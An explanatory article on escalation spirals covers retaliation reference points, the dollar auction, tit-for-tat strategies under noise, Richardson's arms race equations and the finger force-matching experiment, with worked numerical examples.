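# Escalation spirals: how retaliation grows when each reply answers the last move, among people, states, organisms and AI systems

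## What is an escalation spiral, and what is each reply measured against?

An escalation spiral is a sequence of hostile replies in which each side's response provokes the other's next one and the harm grows with each round. The pattern occurs in marriages, strikes, feuds and wars. Social psychologists, game theorists and military strategists have studied it.

"Escalation" is a broader term than "escalation spiral". Pruitt (2007), in *Social Conflict*, applies it whenever a party turns to heavier tactics than before, such as replacing a request with a demand. Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Escalation*, a RAND Corporation study for the US Army, use a stricter definition from an earlier RAND book, which requires the intensity or scope of a conflict to rise past a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. A slightly ruder letter is escalation by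 Pruitt's definition, but by RAND's only if a participant thinks it crosses such a threshold. The two sides may also have different thresholds, so a party can escalate without knowing it, which Mazarr and colleagues call inadvertent escalation.

Retaliation is a hostile act that answers an earlier hostile act. Bartos and Wehr, in *Escalation and Deescalation*, treat it as a special case of reciprocation that often exceeds what the other side did, whereas reciprocation usually matches it. The *gain* of a reply is its size divided by the size of the act it answers. A gain of 1 is an exact match, and anything above 1 is an overshoot.

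Pruitt's example of a spiral comes from a Kentucky coal mine, where miners held 27 wildcat strikes (strikes the union had not authorised) between 1978 and 1980. The managers fired miners and took the union to court, and 115 miners spent a night in jail, but the strikes continued. Bomb threats, sabotage and theft followed, and some miners started bringing guns to work in their cars. The case closely fits Pruitt's definition of a conflict spiral, in which each side's escalation responds to the other's most recent escalation. Pruitt notes that most such sequences subside fairly quickly, unlike this one.

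### Escalation that is not a spiral

Sometimes a party escalates because it expects to gain by it, whatever the other side has just done. Mazarr and colleagues cite Germany's conduct in the First World War as an example. Germany used gas to win battles and invaded Belgium to get around the French army, and neither decision required a comparable French provocation. States also escalate to send a message. The United States bombed industrial targets in North Vietnam mainly to persuade Hanoi that it would lose too much if the war continued.

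In extracts from *On Escalation* (1965) published by the Hudson Institute, the American strategist Herman Kahn observes that either side in a limited conflict could usually win by raising its effort, provided the other side did not cancel the increase by raising its own. Mazarr and colleagues note that opponents often respond to an escalatory act with something heavier than a like-for-like reply, either to undo its effect or to show that they will not be pushed. A chain of moves can therefore start as one side's calculation and become a spiral, in which the previous blow, rather than a plan, sets the size of the next move.

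A single disproportionate reply differs from a spiral, which can consist entirely of replies that are each a little heavier than the last. After Czech fighters assassinated the Nazi governor Reinhard Heydrich, the Germans annihilated the village of Lidice. The reply was far out of proportion to the attack, yet by Bartos and Wehr's account the exchange stopped there, because the Czechs concluded that further extreme acts against the Germans would not serve them. Theorists of deterrence and theorists of spirals have long disputed whether heavy reprisals usually have this effect.

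A lecture outline, the University of Oregon's *Social Conflict*, describes both the conflict spiral and an "aggressor-defender" model, in which one party tries to change the status quo and the other resists. According to Pruitt, people caught in a spiral tend to believe they are defending themselves against an aggressor. Pruitt's example is Ronald Reagan, who denied that there was an arms race with the Soviet Union and said, "they are racing and we are simply trying to keep up."

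Kahn is now known mostly for a metaphor, the escalation ladder. A contemporary review, The Harvard Crimson's *On War and Violence* (1965), described 44 rungs and six thresholds between an "ostensible crisis" and "spasm war", in which a country fires everything it has. Most of the rungs are nuclear. The historian Lawrence Freedman, in Prospect's *Imagining Armageddon*, counts almost thirty ways of using nuclear weapons after their first use at rung fifteen. Kahn offered the ladder as a list of options, with many paths between crisis and all-out war, none of them obligatory. Mazarr and colleagues object that two states may not see the same rungs or agree on which one they are on, and that the image makes escalation look easier to control than it is, since nobody climbs a ladder by accident.

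### Four reference points

Anyone who retaliates follows a reply rule, explicit or not, for deciding how to respond to what they have suffered. The rule needs a reference point to measure the reply against. This might be the other side's last move, the total harm so far, the original stakes (the value of whatever the parties were disputing before anyone retaliated), or a future aim such as deterrence (preventing an attack by making the attacker expect a damaging reply).

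Suppose Ada and Ben run neighbouring market stalls, and both want a strip of pavement worth £20 in extra sales. One morning Ben shoves Ada's crates off the strip and ruins £10 of fruit.

If both of them look only at the last move and match it exactly, Ada ruins £10 of Ben's stock and Ben ruins £10 of hers. The damage stays the same with each move, but nothing in the rule stops them from going on until they run out of stock. If each reply instead does 50% more damage than the last move, Ada's reply costs Ben £15, his costs her £22.50, and her next one costs him £33.75. By then the two have destroyed £81.25 of goods over a strip worth £20.

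The damage grows if Ada and Ben each make every reply equal to the running total of what the other has done. Ada's first reply is £10 and so is Ben's, as under matching. But Ben has now hit Ada twice, so her next reply is £20. His next is £30, and hers after that is £50. Both can truthfully say that no single reply exceeded the total harm they had suffered, yet the damage climbs by roughly three-fifths at each step because they keep counting harm they have already answered. If they instead subtract what they have inflicted from what they have suffered, the account balances after Ada's first reply and neither has a reason to retaliate again. Real disputants seem to keep the one-sided list. Pruitt writes that each hostile action in a spiral adds a new grievance to the other side's list, and doesn't mention anyone crossing grievances off.

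If Ada and Ben measure each reply against the original stakes, the quarrel ends early. Ada may ruin £10 of Ben's stock, but by then the two have destroyed as much as the strip is worth, and a second reply would make no sense to anyone still thinking about the strip.

If Ada's aim is to keep Ben off the strip in future, the value of the fruit hardly affects her reply. The strip is worth £20 to him, so she decides that he must expect to lose more than that, and she wrecks £25 of his stock. If she has judged him correctly, Ben does not retaliate. If he sets out to deter her in turn, the size of his reply depends on what he thinks would stop her, and it may well exceed £25.

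| Reply measured against | Ada's first reply | Ben's reply | Ada's next reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last move, exact match | £10 | £10 | £10 |
| Last move, half as much again | £15 | £22.50 | £33.75 |
| Running total, own blows ignored | £10 | £10 | £20 |
| Running total, own blows subtracted | £10 | nothing | nothing |
| Original stakes of £20 | £10 | nothing | nothing |
| Future aim (deterrence) | £25 | nothing, or possibly more than £25 | depends on Ben |

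Ada's first reply is £10 in four of the six rows, so an observer who saw only that reply could not tell which rule she was following. The differences appear in the second and third replies.

Actual reply rules often mix these measures, and the law of self-defence does so openly. According to slides from ISMLLW (2024), the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War, a proportionate defence depends on both the force needed to counter the attack and the scale of the attack itself. *Regulating Armed Reprisals*, a law article by Beer that argues for permitting limited military replies to small attacks, starts with the harm to the victim and adjusts the permitted force up or down according to what is needed to deter a repeat. It would rule out a strike for revenge. But the state that is hit sees only the size of the strike, and has to guess how much of it was an answer to the last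 attack and how much was a warning about the next.

Planners also use the last move as a baseline for restraint. Mazarr and colleagues judge the escalatory risk of an American policy option by 15 factors, one of which is whether the option departs from a proportional tit-for-tat series and goes well beyond the current exchange.

The original stakes are the reference point that the parties are most likely to abandon as a conflict goes on. The University of Oregon outline describes the parties' goals shifting from doing well, to winning, to hurting the other side, and Pruitt likewise describes people who come to want to punish, discredit or defeat their opponent. Once Ada wants Ben out of the market, the £20 no longer limits her replies.

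### The dollar auction

The economist Martin Shubik devised a party game in which players stop responding to the original stakes, even though no one gets angry. An auctioneer sells a dollar bill to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay and gets nothing. *The Dollar Auction game* (Shubik, 1971) presents this as a paradox of escalation. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) quotes the rules and works through the bidding.

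Let bids rise in steps of five cents. A bidder who stands at 95 cents and faces a bid of one dollar can quit and lose 95 cents, or bid $1.05 and, if that wins, lose only five. Against the last bid, paying $1.05 for a dollar is the better choice. The same comparison holds at every stage:

| Own bid | Rival's bid | Result of quitting | Result of topping the rival and winning | The two standing bids together |
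|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | $0.25 | −$0.20 | +$0.70 | $0.45 |
| $0.50 | $0.55 | −$0.50 | +$0.40 | $1.05 |
| $0.95 | $1.00 | −$0.95 | −$0.05 | $1.95 |
| $1.45 | $1.50 | −$1.45 | −$0.55 | $2.95 |

In every row, a raise that wins leaves the bidder 90 cents better off than quitting, which is the dollar prize minus the ten cents it takes to move from five cents behind to five cents ahead. The bidder pays the money already committed either way, so it never gives them a reason to stop. At 50 and 55 cents, the two bids together exceed the value of the prize, and above a dollar even the winner loses money. Shubik reported that total payments of three to five dollars were not uncommon at parties.

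The bidder gains the 90 cents only if the rival then gives up. A bidder planning just one more raise risks ten cents for a chance at a dollar, so the raise is worth making whenever the rival is more than 10 per cent likely to quit. Ødegaard and Zheng (2022), in *Trilateral escalation in the dollar auction*, describe an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone) based on that threshold. When only two bidders remain active, the one behind raises with probability 1 − 2δ/*v*, where *v* is the prize and δ the bidding step. For a dollar and five-cent steps that is 90 per cent, which leaves the 10 per cent chance of quitting at which a raise breaks even. Two such bidders who had reached 5 and 10 cents would go on to pay more than a dollar between them about 39 per cent of the time, and more than three dollars about 5 per cent of the time. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017),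 in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, nevertheless proved, against Shubik's conjecture, that no equilibrium brings in expected (average) revenue above the value of the prize. If three to five dollars really was a common total, Shubik's guests held on longer than this theory predicts, although recollections of parties are weak evidence.

O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, argued that the game is "not innately a trap". When each of two players has $2.50 to spend, and both know it, the first should bid 60 cents and the other should stay out. The reasoning works backwards from the limit. A player who has already bid $1.55 would pay another 95 cents to reach $2.50 and take the dollar for certain, so no sensible player challenges a bid of $1.55. Similarly, a player at 60 cents would raise to $1.55 if challenged, so no sensible player challenges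 60 cents either. This argument requires a known limit. *On the Rationality of Escalation* (2010) analyses an auction that can go on forever. Even never bidding fails as an equilibrium there, because if one player is certain to stay out, the other can take the prize with a single small bid.

The auction therefore shows that a series of steps, each reasonable compared with the one before, can carry the total past anything the prize could justify. It does not show that people who look ahead must escalate this way.

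The dollar auction also leaves out much of what drives a quarrel. The bidders don't injure each other directly, since the money goes to the auctioneer, so nobody has a grievance to avenge. Everyone hears each bid correctly. The prize remains a dollar throughout, while Ada's aim may shift from getting the strip of pavement to ruining Ben. For O'Neill, the main likeness to international conflict is that governments also commit resources they will not get back.

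### The prisoner's dilemma and tit for tat

Game theorists model mutual injury with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so two players who each follow their own interest get 1 point each when they could have had 3.

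Repetition changes the calculation because players can respond to each other's earlier moves. The simplest rule for doing so, *tit for tat*, is to cooperate in the first round and then copy the other side's previous move. Anatol Rapoport entered it in two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, and it won both. Against tit for tat, a player who defects once and then cooperates scores 5 points in the first round and 0 in the second, compared with a total of 6 for cooperating in both. A player who keeps defecting scores 7 over three rounds, compared with 9 for cooperating throughout.

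Tit for tat is the purest form of last-move matching. It doesn't depend on the running total or on what the game is worth, and its gain is exactly 1. If two players both use it, a single mistaken defection can still lead them to punish each other in turn. But they cannot spiral in the strict sense, because every defection is the same size and so no reply can be more harmful than the move it answers. The harm per round can rise only if the players have moves of different sizes, as Ada and Ben do.

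## When does a chain of replies grow, persist or die out?

If every reply is *g* times the size of the blow it answers, the second reply is *g* × *g* times the opening blow, and the *n*th is *g* to the power *n* times the opening blow. The blows therefore shrink when *g*, the gain, is below 1, stay the same size when it is exactly 1, and grow when it is above 1. The table shows how an opening blow of £10 changes over eight replies at three gains. The highest gain, 1.38, comes from a laboratory experiment that the next section describes.

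| Gain | 1st reply | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | £8.00 | £6.40 | £5.12 | £4.10 | £3.28 | £2.62 | £2.10 | £1.68 |
| 1 | £10 | £10 | £10 | £10 | £10 | £10 | £10 | £10 |
| 1.38 | £13.80 | £19.04 | £26.28 | £36.27 | £50.05 | £69.07 | £95.31 | £131.53 |

An observer would have trouble telling these quarrels apart at the start, when the largest and smallest replies are less than £6 apart. By the eighth reply, the blow is about 13 times the opening one at a gain of 1.38, having doubled roughly every two replies, and about a sixth of it at a gain of 0.8. Even if the exchange at 0.8 never stopped, the total damage could not exceed £50, which is the opening £10 divided by 1 − 0.8.

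When the two parties have different gains, the product of the gains decides the outcome. Suppose Ada has a gain of 1.5, so she answers each blow with one and a half times as much, and Ben has a gain of 0.6. Ben's £10 brings £15 from Ada, then £9 from Ben, £13.50 from Ada and £8.10 from Ben. Each full exchange multiplies the blows by 0.9, so the quarrel dies out even though Ada hits back harder every time. If Ben's gain is 0.8, the product is 1.2 and the quarrel grows, although Ben never hits back as hard as Ada hit him. One party's restraint therefore ends the quarrel only if it brings the product below 1. Against an opponent with a gain of 1.38, that requires a gain below about 0.72.

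No one's gain stays constant, because people run out of fruit, money or ammunition. Pruitt observed that most conflict spirals subside fairly quickly, which suggests that the product of the gains usually starts below 1 or soon falls below it.

### Replies measured against the original injury

The arithmetic so far assumes that each side looks only at the last move. The following illustration drops that assumption but keeps the gain of 1.38. The numbers are invented. *S* is the original injury, Ben's first £10 of damage.

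If both parties always answer *S*, however long ago it happened, every reply is *gS*, or £13.80. The replies never grow, but nothing in the rule ends the exchange.

A party might also respond partly to the original injury and partly to the latest blow. Let *w* be the weight on the original injury. Each reply is then *wS* + (1 − *w*)*g* × the last blow. With *w* at 0.4, each reply is £4 plus 0.828 times the last blow. While the blows are small, the fixed £4 exceeds the 17.2 per cent of the last blow that is left out of the reply, so the blows grow. They level off at £23.26, or about 2.3*S*, where 17.2 per cent of a blow equals £4. If the parties also exaggerate the original injury by 38 per cent, the blows level off at about 3.2*S*. In both versions the blows settle as long as (1 − *w*)*g* is below 1. At a gain of 1.38, this requires a weight of at least 28 per cent on the original injury.

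If each party answers only the harm it has suffered minus the harm it has inflicted, one exactly matching reply ends the quarrel, as before. With a gain of 1.38, Ada's first reply exceeds the harm she suffered by £3.80, so Ben has something to answer. But his reply is only £5.24, and each later reply is 38 per cent of the one before.

| Reply measured against | 1st reply | 2nd | 4th | 8th | In the long run |
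|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last blow | £13.80 | £19.04 | £36.27 | £131.53 | grows without limit |
| Original injury | £13.80 | £13.80 | £13.80 | £13.80 | stays at £13.80 |
| 40% original injury, 60% last blow | £12.28 | £14.17 | £17.03 | £20.33 | levels off at £23.26 |
| Unpaid harm | £13.80 | £5.24 | £0.76 | £0.02 | dies out |

The tendency to overshoot is the same in all four rows, but the blows grow without limit only in the first. The other three rules require more of Ada and Ben. They have to remember the same original injury, and to answer only harm that hasn't yet been returned, they have to roughly agree on how much harm each has done.

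### Richardson's arms race

The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. His arms race model is the best-known mathematical description of how two parties keep reacting to each other. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* explain it in detail.

Let *x* and *y* be the levels of arms of two nations. Richardson supposed that three things determine how fast the first nation arms. The rival's arms push the rate up by *ky*, where *k* is a reaction coefficient. The burden of its own arms pulls the rate down by *ax*, where *a* is a fatigue coefficient. A constant *G* stands for its grievance against the rival, and is negative if the nation is content. The second nation has its own coefficients *l* and *b* and its own grievance *H*:

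d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *G*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *H*

Suppose *y* stays fixed. The first nation then adjusts its arms until *ax* equals *ky* + *G*, so each extra unit of the rival's arms eventually adds *k*/*a* units to its own. Likewise, each extra unit of *x* eventually adds *l*/*b* units to *y*. The outcome again depends on the product of these two gains, *kl*/(*ab*). If it is less than 1, each round of reaction is smaller than the last and the race settles at a balance point, where the first nation's arms are (*bG* + *kH*)/(*ab* − *kl*). If it is greater than 1, the race runs away.

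The full solution confirms this. Departures from the balance point change as e^(λ*t*), where λ is a root of λ² + (*a* + *b*)λ + (*ab* − *kl*) = 0. Both roots are real, and they have sum −(*a* + *b*) and product *ab* − *kl*. The sum is negative, so at least one root is negative. When *ab* is larger than *kl*, the product is positive, so both roots are negative and every departure shrinks. When *ab* is smaller, one root is positive and arms grow exponentially.

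Grievance, like the original injury *S* in the mixed rule above, is a constant input to the chain, and the gains determine how much the chain amplifies it. Two identical nations with a fatigue coefficient of 1 and a grievance of 10 would each hold 10 units of arms if they did not react to each other. With a reaction coefficient of 0.8 each would hold 50, with 0.9 each would hold 100, and with 1.1 they would never stop adding arms.

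Disarmament doesn't last in this model unless the grievances also end. If both nations scrapped all their arms, *x* and *y* would fall to zero, then start rising again at the rates *G* and *H*. Richardson was more troubled by the reverse case, in which two contented nations, with *G* and *H* both negative, can still enter an arms race once their arms pass a certain level, if *kl* exceeds *ab*. He thought much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is "really only defensiveness".

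Richardson also tried a version in which each nation reacts to the gap between the rival's arms and its own. That race can never grow without limit, because a nation that has caught up has nothing left to react to. Since arms races do occur, he concluded that this kind of rivalry could not fully explain them.

Richardson tested the model on the defence budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. Together they spent £199.2 million in 1909 and £289.0 million in 1913. He treated trade between the two alliances as goodwill that offset part of the threat, and found that the yearly increase in spending was almost exactly proportional to the excess over about £195 million. That excess roughly doubled every year, from £4.2 million in 1909 to £9.8 million, £19.9 million, £43.7 million and finally £94.0 million in 1913. The fit is impressive, but it is a straight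 line through four points, and Richardson chose both the slope of the line and the £195 million to suit the data.

### Objections to the model

Smith (2020) points out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that military spending would also grow exponentially if each country's arms industry expanded by itself, or if both countries were reacting to a third. The coefficients are also hard to interpret. Richardson took *a* to measure the burden of arms, but it could instead measure how quickly a country moves towards a desired level, or bureaucratic inertia. If the model fits poorly, a researcher can't tell whether the theory is wrong or the exchange rate, time lag or measure of arms was badly chosen. Researchers can also keep changing these choices until the model fits.

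Some governments have followed a rule much like Richardson's. Before the First World War, Britain aimed to have a fleet as large as the next two navies combined. But Smith judges that statistical studies have found only limited evidence of stable equations of this type. The apparent exception was India and Pakistan, whose military budgets seemed to follow a steady pattern of action and reaction from 1962 to 1997. That pattern broke down at about the time both countries became nuclear powers.

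Richardson himself described his equations as what people would do "if they did not stop to think". Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, makes this the main objection. States in Richardson's model react automatically and never make a decision, either about how much to build or about whether to attack. In Fearon's alternative, two states decide in each period whether to add a unit of arms and whether to go to war, and an attacker wins if it has at least *m* times as many arms as the defender. If the states are patient and want each other's territory enough, both build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other stood still. That level is the smallest whole number greater than 1/(*m* − 1):

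| Advantage an attacker needs (*m*) | Units each state builds before stopping |
|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 to 1 | 3 |
| 1.1 to 1 | 11 |

In this build-up, the states are looking ahead to a possible attack, though from outside each would seem to be answering the other's last move by adding a unit whenever the other does. They stop at a level they could have worked out in advance, and go on building forever only when *m* falls to 1, so that the slightest advantage wins a war. In a more realistic version, where arms affect only the probability of winning, the states sometimes fight at once because building up to a safe level would cost too much.

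Real governments also react late, since it takes time to gather intelligence, debate budgets and build factories. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, added a delay to both the reaction and the fatigue terms. They proved that a race with *ab* larger than *kl*, which would settle if both nations reacted at once, settles only when the delay is below a threshold. For two identical nations, the threshold is π/2 divided by (*a* + *k*). If *a* is 1 per year and *k* is 0.8, that is about ten and a half months. With a longer delay, arms levels swing ever more widely around the balance point, because each nation keeps building after reaching the level it can bear and then keeps cutting for too long. The threshold is a third of the one Hill had calculated earlier.

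Faria and Martynyuk conclude that a slow enough reaction makes peace impossible even if both sides want it. That goes further than their mathematics, which models levels of arms but not war. The result also depends on each nation noticing its own burden as late as it notices the rival's arms. If nations felt their own burden immediately and noticed only the rival's arms late, no delay could make such a race unstable, because each reaction would still be smaller than the change that caused it.

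### One mistake between two tit-for-tat players

Delays make a party respond to out-of-date moves, and mistakes make it respond to moves the other side never intended or never made. A player may carry out a move wrongly or misread the other player's move, and game theorists call both kinds of mistake noise. Tit for tat performs badly with either kind. The table shows two tit-for-tat players, with the usual payoffs, after one of them, Ada, defects by accident in the second round.

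| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | cooperates | defects by mistake | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |
| Ben | cooperates | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| Points (Ada, Ben) | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 |

Ben copies Ada's mistake, Ada copies his reply, and they keep taking turns punishing each other. Each now averages 2.5 points a round, down from 3. Geritz (2011) notes in *Evolution and the Theory of Games* that a misread move starts the same cycle, which lasts until the next mistake.

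The next mistake can lead to either peace or mutual defection. Suppose it is Ada's turn to defect and Ben's to cooperate. If Ada cooperates by mistake, peace returns. If Ben defects by mistake, both keep defecting until another mistake occurs. The two errors are equally likely. A mistake during either peace or mutual defection makes the players take turns defecting again. Over a long game, they therefore spend half their time taking turns, a quarter in peace and a quarter in mutual defection.

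The four possible outcomes (both cooperate, only Ada defects, only Ben defects, both defect) thus become equally common. Each player cooperates only half the time, and the average payoff falls from 3 to (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4, or 2.25. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) gives the same average. Rarer mistakes make each phase longer but don't change the proportions. A phase lasts about 50 rounds if each player errs in one move in a hundred, and about 500 if mistakes are ten times rarer. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) explains that rare errors lead to the same mix of outcomes in the long run, however the game began.

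An accidental defection does more damage when players move alternately, as people in a quarrel often do. Neill (2001), in *Optimality Under Noise*, shows that one such accident between two tit-for-tat players makes both defect on every turn. Ben defects because Ada did, Ada defects because Ben did, and neither sees a cooperative move to copy. The gain is exactly 1 whether players move simultaneously or alternately, so the effect of a single accident persists until another accident cancels it.

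*Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) compares classes of strategy by how much repeated play helps cooperation evolve in a population. When players follow fixed rules based only on the opponent's last move, repetition helps a great deal if nobody makes errors, but it doesn't help if any error is possible.

Axelrod's tournaments had no noise. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving 1980 programs running again and replayed the contest 25,000 times, with tit for tat winning about 63 per cent of the time. When they added noise by reversing 1 per cent of moves at random, tit for tat fell from first place to 28th out of 63, and average cooperation dropped from 75 to 65 per cent.

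### Generosity

The simplest remedy is *generous tit for tat*, in which a player always returns cooperation but retaliates against only some defections. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the usual recommendation is to forgive one defection in three.

That figure is the highest rate of forgiveness that doesn't make defection profitable. Suppose Ada forgives a defection with probability *q*. If Ben defects once and then goes back to cooperating, he gains 2 points in that round (5 instead of 3). In the next round Ada retaliates with probability 1 − *q*, and retaliation loses him 3 points, so his expected loss is 3(1 − *q*). Ben gains nothing overall if that loss is at least 2, so *q* can be at most one-third.

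Between two generous players, each defection draws a retaliatory defection two times out of three, so the average gain is two-thirds. An accidental defection leads to an average of two retaliatory defections before cooperation resumes, and the chain has about a 4 per cent chance of reaching an eighth reply. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) contains a more general theorem, covering a broad class of cooperative strategies. If both players have some chance of cooperating after any defection, then without further mistakes they always end in mutual cooperation, which tit for tat does not guarantee.

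Forgiveness loses the most points against someone who never cooperates. A constant defector gets 1 point a round from a tit-for-tat player, but averages 2.33 from a generous player, who averages 0.67. In a population of only generous players and constant defectors, the generous players score higher on average if defectors make up less than two-thirds of the population, and lower if they make up more. In a population of only tit-for-tat players and constant defectors, the tit-for-tat players score higher whatever the proportions, even with the points they lose to mistakes among themselves. This fits the remark by Boerlijst and colleagues that generous players do badly among defectors and need some other strategy to establish cooperation first.

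In *Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1993), the political scientist Jonathan Bendor found that this conflict extends well beyond generous tit for tat. When players can't observe each other's moves reliably, they face a sharp trade-off between being cooperative and being hard to exploit. Because they can't tell an accident from an attack, responding well to one means responding badly to the other.

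### Contrition

The economist Robert Sugden proposed *contrite tit for tat*, which avoids part of this trade-off. The strategy tracks whether each player is in good or bad standing. A player who defects without provocation falls into bad standing, and returns to good standing by cooperating. A player in good standing who defects against one in bad standing stays in good standing. Someone following the strategy defects only when they are in good standing and the other player is not.

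If Ada defects by mistake, she loses her good standing. In the next round Ben justifiably defects, while Ada cooperates and accepts the punishment. Both are then in good standing and cooperate again. The exchange ends after one mistaken defection and one reply, just as it would if Ada and Ben retaliated only for harm that had not yet been answered. A constant defector gains nothing extra, because it never regains good standing and the contrite player never has to forgive it.

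The strategy works only if both players agree on what happened. Boerlijst and colleagues consider a case in which Ada wrongly believes that Ben defected. She punishes him and thinks she is justified. Ben sees an unprovoked defection, so he feels justified in punishing her. Ada takes that for a second offence, and they keep taking turns punishing each other, averaging 2.5 points a round, just as two tit-for-tat players would.

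A third strategy, *Pavlov*, corrects both kinds of mistake. A Pavlov player cooperates only if both players made the same move in the previous round. After an accidental defection, two Pavlov players both defect for one round and then, because they made the same move, both cooperate again. But a Pavlov player also cooperates with a constant defector every second round, so the defector averages 3 points per round, as much as mutual cooperation would bring.

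| Strategy used by both players | After an accidental defection | After a misread move | Constant defector's average against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | take turns defecting until the next mistake | the same | 1 |
| Generous tit for tat | two retaliations on average | the same | 2.33 |
| Contrite tit for tat | one retaliation | take turns defecting until the next mistake | 1 |
| Pavlov | one round of mutual defection | one defection, then one round of mutual defection | 3 |

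Boerlijst and colleagues also simulated populations in which strategies multiplied according to their scores while random new ones kept appearing. They started 100 populations with only constant defectors and raised the reward for a lone defection to 5.5. Contrite tit for tat or close relatives of it took over in 79 of them. But the only mistakes in these simulations were accidental moves, which contrition handles well.

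### Tournaments and experiments with noise

In a computer tournament with noise, Bendor, Kramer and Stout's *When in Doubt* (1991) found that the effective strategies were generous ones, which cooperated more than their partners did, while tit for tat did rather poorly. Wu and Axelrod's *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995) found that the best way to handle noise depends on the other players. Generous tit for tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise, but against those that had, contrite tit for tat restored cooperation faster and without the risk of exploitation. Pavlov, another strategy they tested, was not robust.

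In the replay of Axelrod's tournament with 1 per cent noise, by contrast, the winning program cooperated in 61 per cent of its moves, slightly less than the average entry, while tit for tat cooperated in 70 per cent. Programs that cooperated less than their opponents tended to do better. Knight and colleagues caution that the comparison is a little unfair, since the entrants wrote for a game without mistakes and many would have built in some forgiveness had they known about the noise. Otto Borufsen's entry, which already had some forgiveness built in, finished in the top ten. It mostly plays tit for tat, but it can break out of mutual or alternating defection, and it switches to constant defection against opponents that seem random or hostile.

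These results are easier to reconcile if generosity helps a player mainly when the other players will return it. A player that cooperates a little less than the others does better when many of its opponents are exploitable, but worse when they are reciprocators. None of the tournaments can show which of these conditions more closely resembles a real dispute.

When moves can go wrong by accident, people tend to look further back than the last move. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money at Harvard. In most sessions a computer reversed one intended move in eight, and players saw their partner's actual move but not the intended one. Where the payoffs could support cooperation, players still cooperated 63 to 77 per cent of the time just after a partner's first defection, compared with 13 to 42 per cent in similar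 games without errors. Relatively few used tit for tat. A common choice was to punish only after two defections in a row, so that a single accident drew no reply. With the payoffs used in this section, an opponent who understood that rule could defect every other round and average 4 points.

In the version of the experiment where cooperating gave the partner only one and a half times what it cost the player, players cooperated 32 per cent of the time. Constant defection was the most common strategy there and earned more than any other, including patient ones.

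## Why do people who mean to hit back equally hit back harder?

The gain of 1.38 used in the last section comes from an experiment reported in *Two Eyes for an Eye* (Shergill, Bays and colleagues, 2003), in which pairs of volunteers pressed on each other's fingers. Each trial began when a motor pressed one person's left index finger with 0.25 newtons, about the weight of 25 grams. The two then took turns using their right index finger to press for three seconds on the other's left one, through a sensor that recorded the force. The experimenters had told both to return the same force they had just felt, but neither knew the other's instructions.

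The force escalated in all six pairs. Over eight turns it rose by an average of 3.2 newtons, or 38 per cent a turn. A press that began at the weight of a few coins ended near the weight of a full can of drink. Shergill and colleagues compare this to two children trading blows who each protest that the other hit harder, and on their account both children are honestly reporting what they felt.

### Misjudging one's own force

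To find out why the force rose, Shergill and colleagues tested 12 more people, one at a time. A motor pressed each person's left index finger with a force between 0.5 and 2.75 newtons, and the person then tried to reproduce that force. People consistently pressed too hard when they used their right index finger to press on the left one, but were much more accurate when they used a joystick to control the motor.

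The proposed explanation is *sensory attenuation*. When people move, the brain predicts what the movement will feel like and weakens that sensation, so that touches from outside stand out. Shergill and colleagues estimate that a force feels about half as strong when people produce it themselves. Someone trying to match a remembered touch therefore keeps pushing until the weakened sensation feels equal to it. When people control the force with a joystick, a machine applies it, and the brain doesn't make the usual prediction.

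The follow-up differed from the paired experiment in which finger people used to judge their own force. In the paired experiment, people pressed on someone else's finger, so they had to judge by the finger doing the pressing. The 12 people in the follow-up judged by the resting finger. Earlier studies had found weakened sensation in moving fingers too, so the explanation is plausible for the pairs, but the joystick test covered only the resting finger.

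Larger samples confirm the basic overshoot. In *Methodological considerations for the force-matching task*, McNaughton, Hope and colleagues (2022) had 138 people match four forces, either by pressing directly on their own finger or by moving a slider that controlled a motor. The table shows the average force they produced and the implied gain.

| Force to match | Produced by pressing | Gain | Produced with the slider | Gain |
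|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 N | 1.49 N | 1.49 | 0.88 N | 0.88 |
| 1.5 N | 2.02 N | 1.35 | 1.30 N | 0.87 |
| 2 N | 2.53 N | 1.27 | 1.69 N | 0.85 |
| 2.5 N | 2.89 N | 1.16 | 2.01 N | 0.80 |

People did not improve over the session, even with 64 attempts each. When they pressed directly, the ratio of the force they returned to the force they felt fell as the force grew. When they used the slider, they returned less force than they felt. If pairs behaved as these individuals did, an exchange of direct presses would grow more slowly as it went on, and an exchange by slider would die out.

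People also varied widely. The average overshoot when pressing was 0.47 newtons, with a standard deviation of 0.76. If the errors followed a normal curve, about a quarter of people would have pressed too lightly. Whether a chain grows depends on the product of the two people's gains, so some pairs would probably not escalate. Six pairs are too few to show how often that happens.

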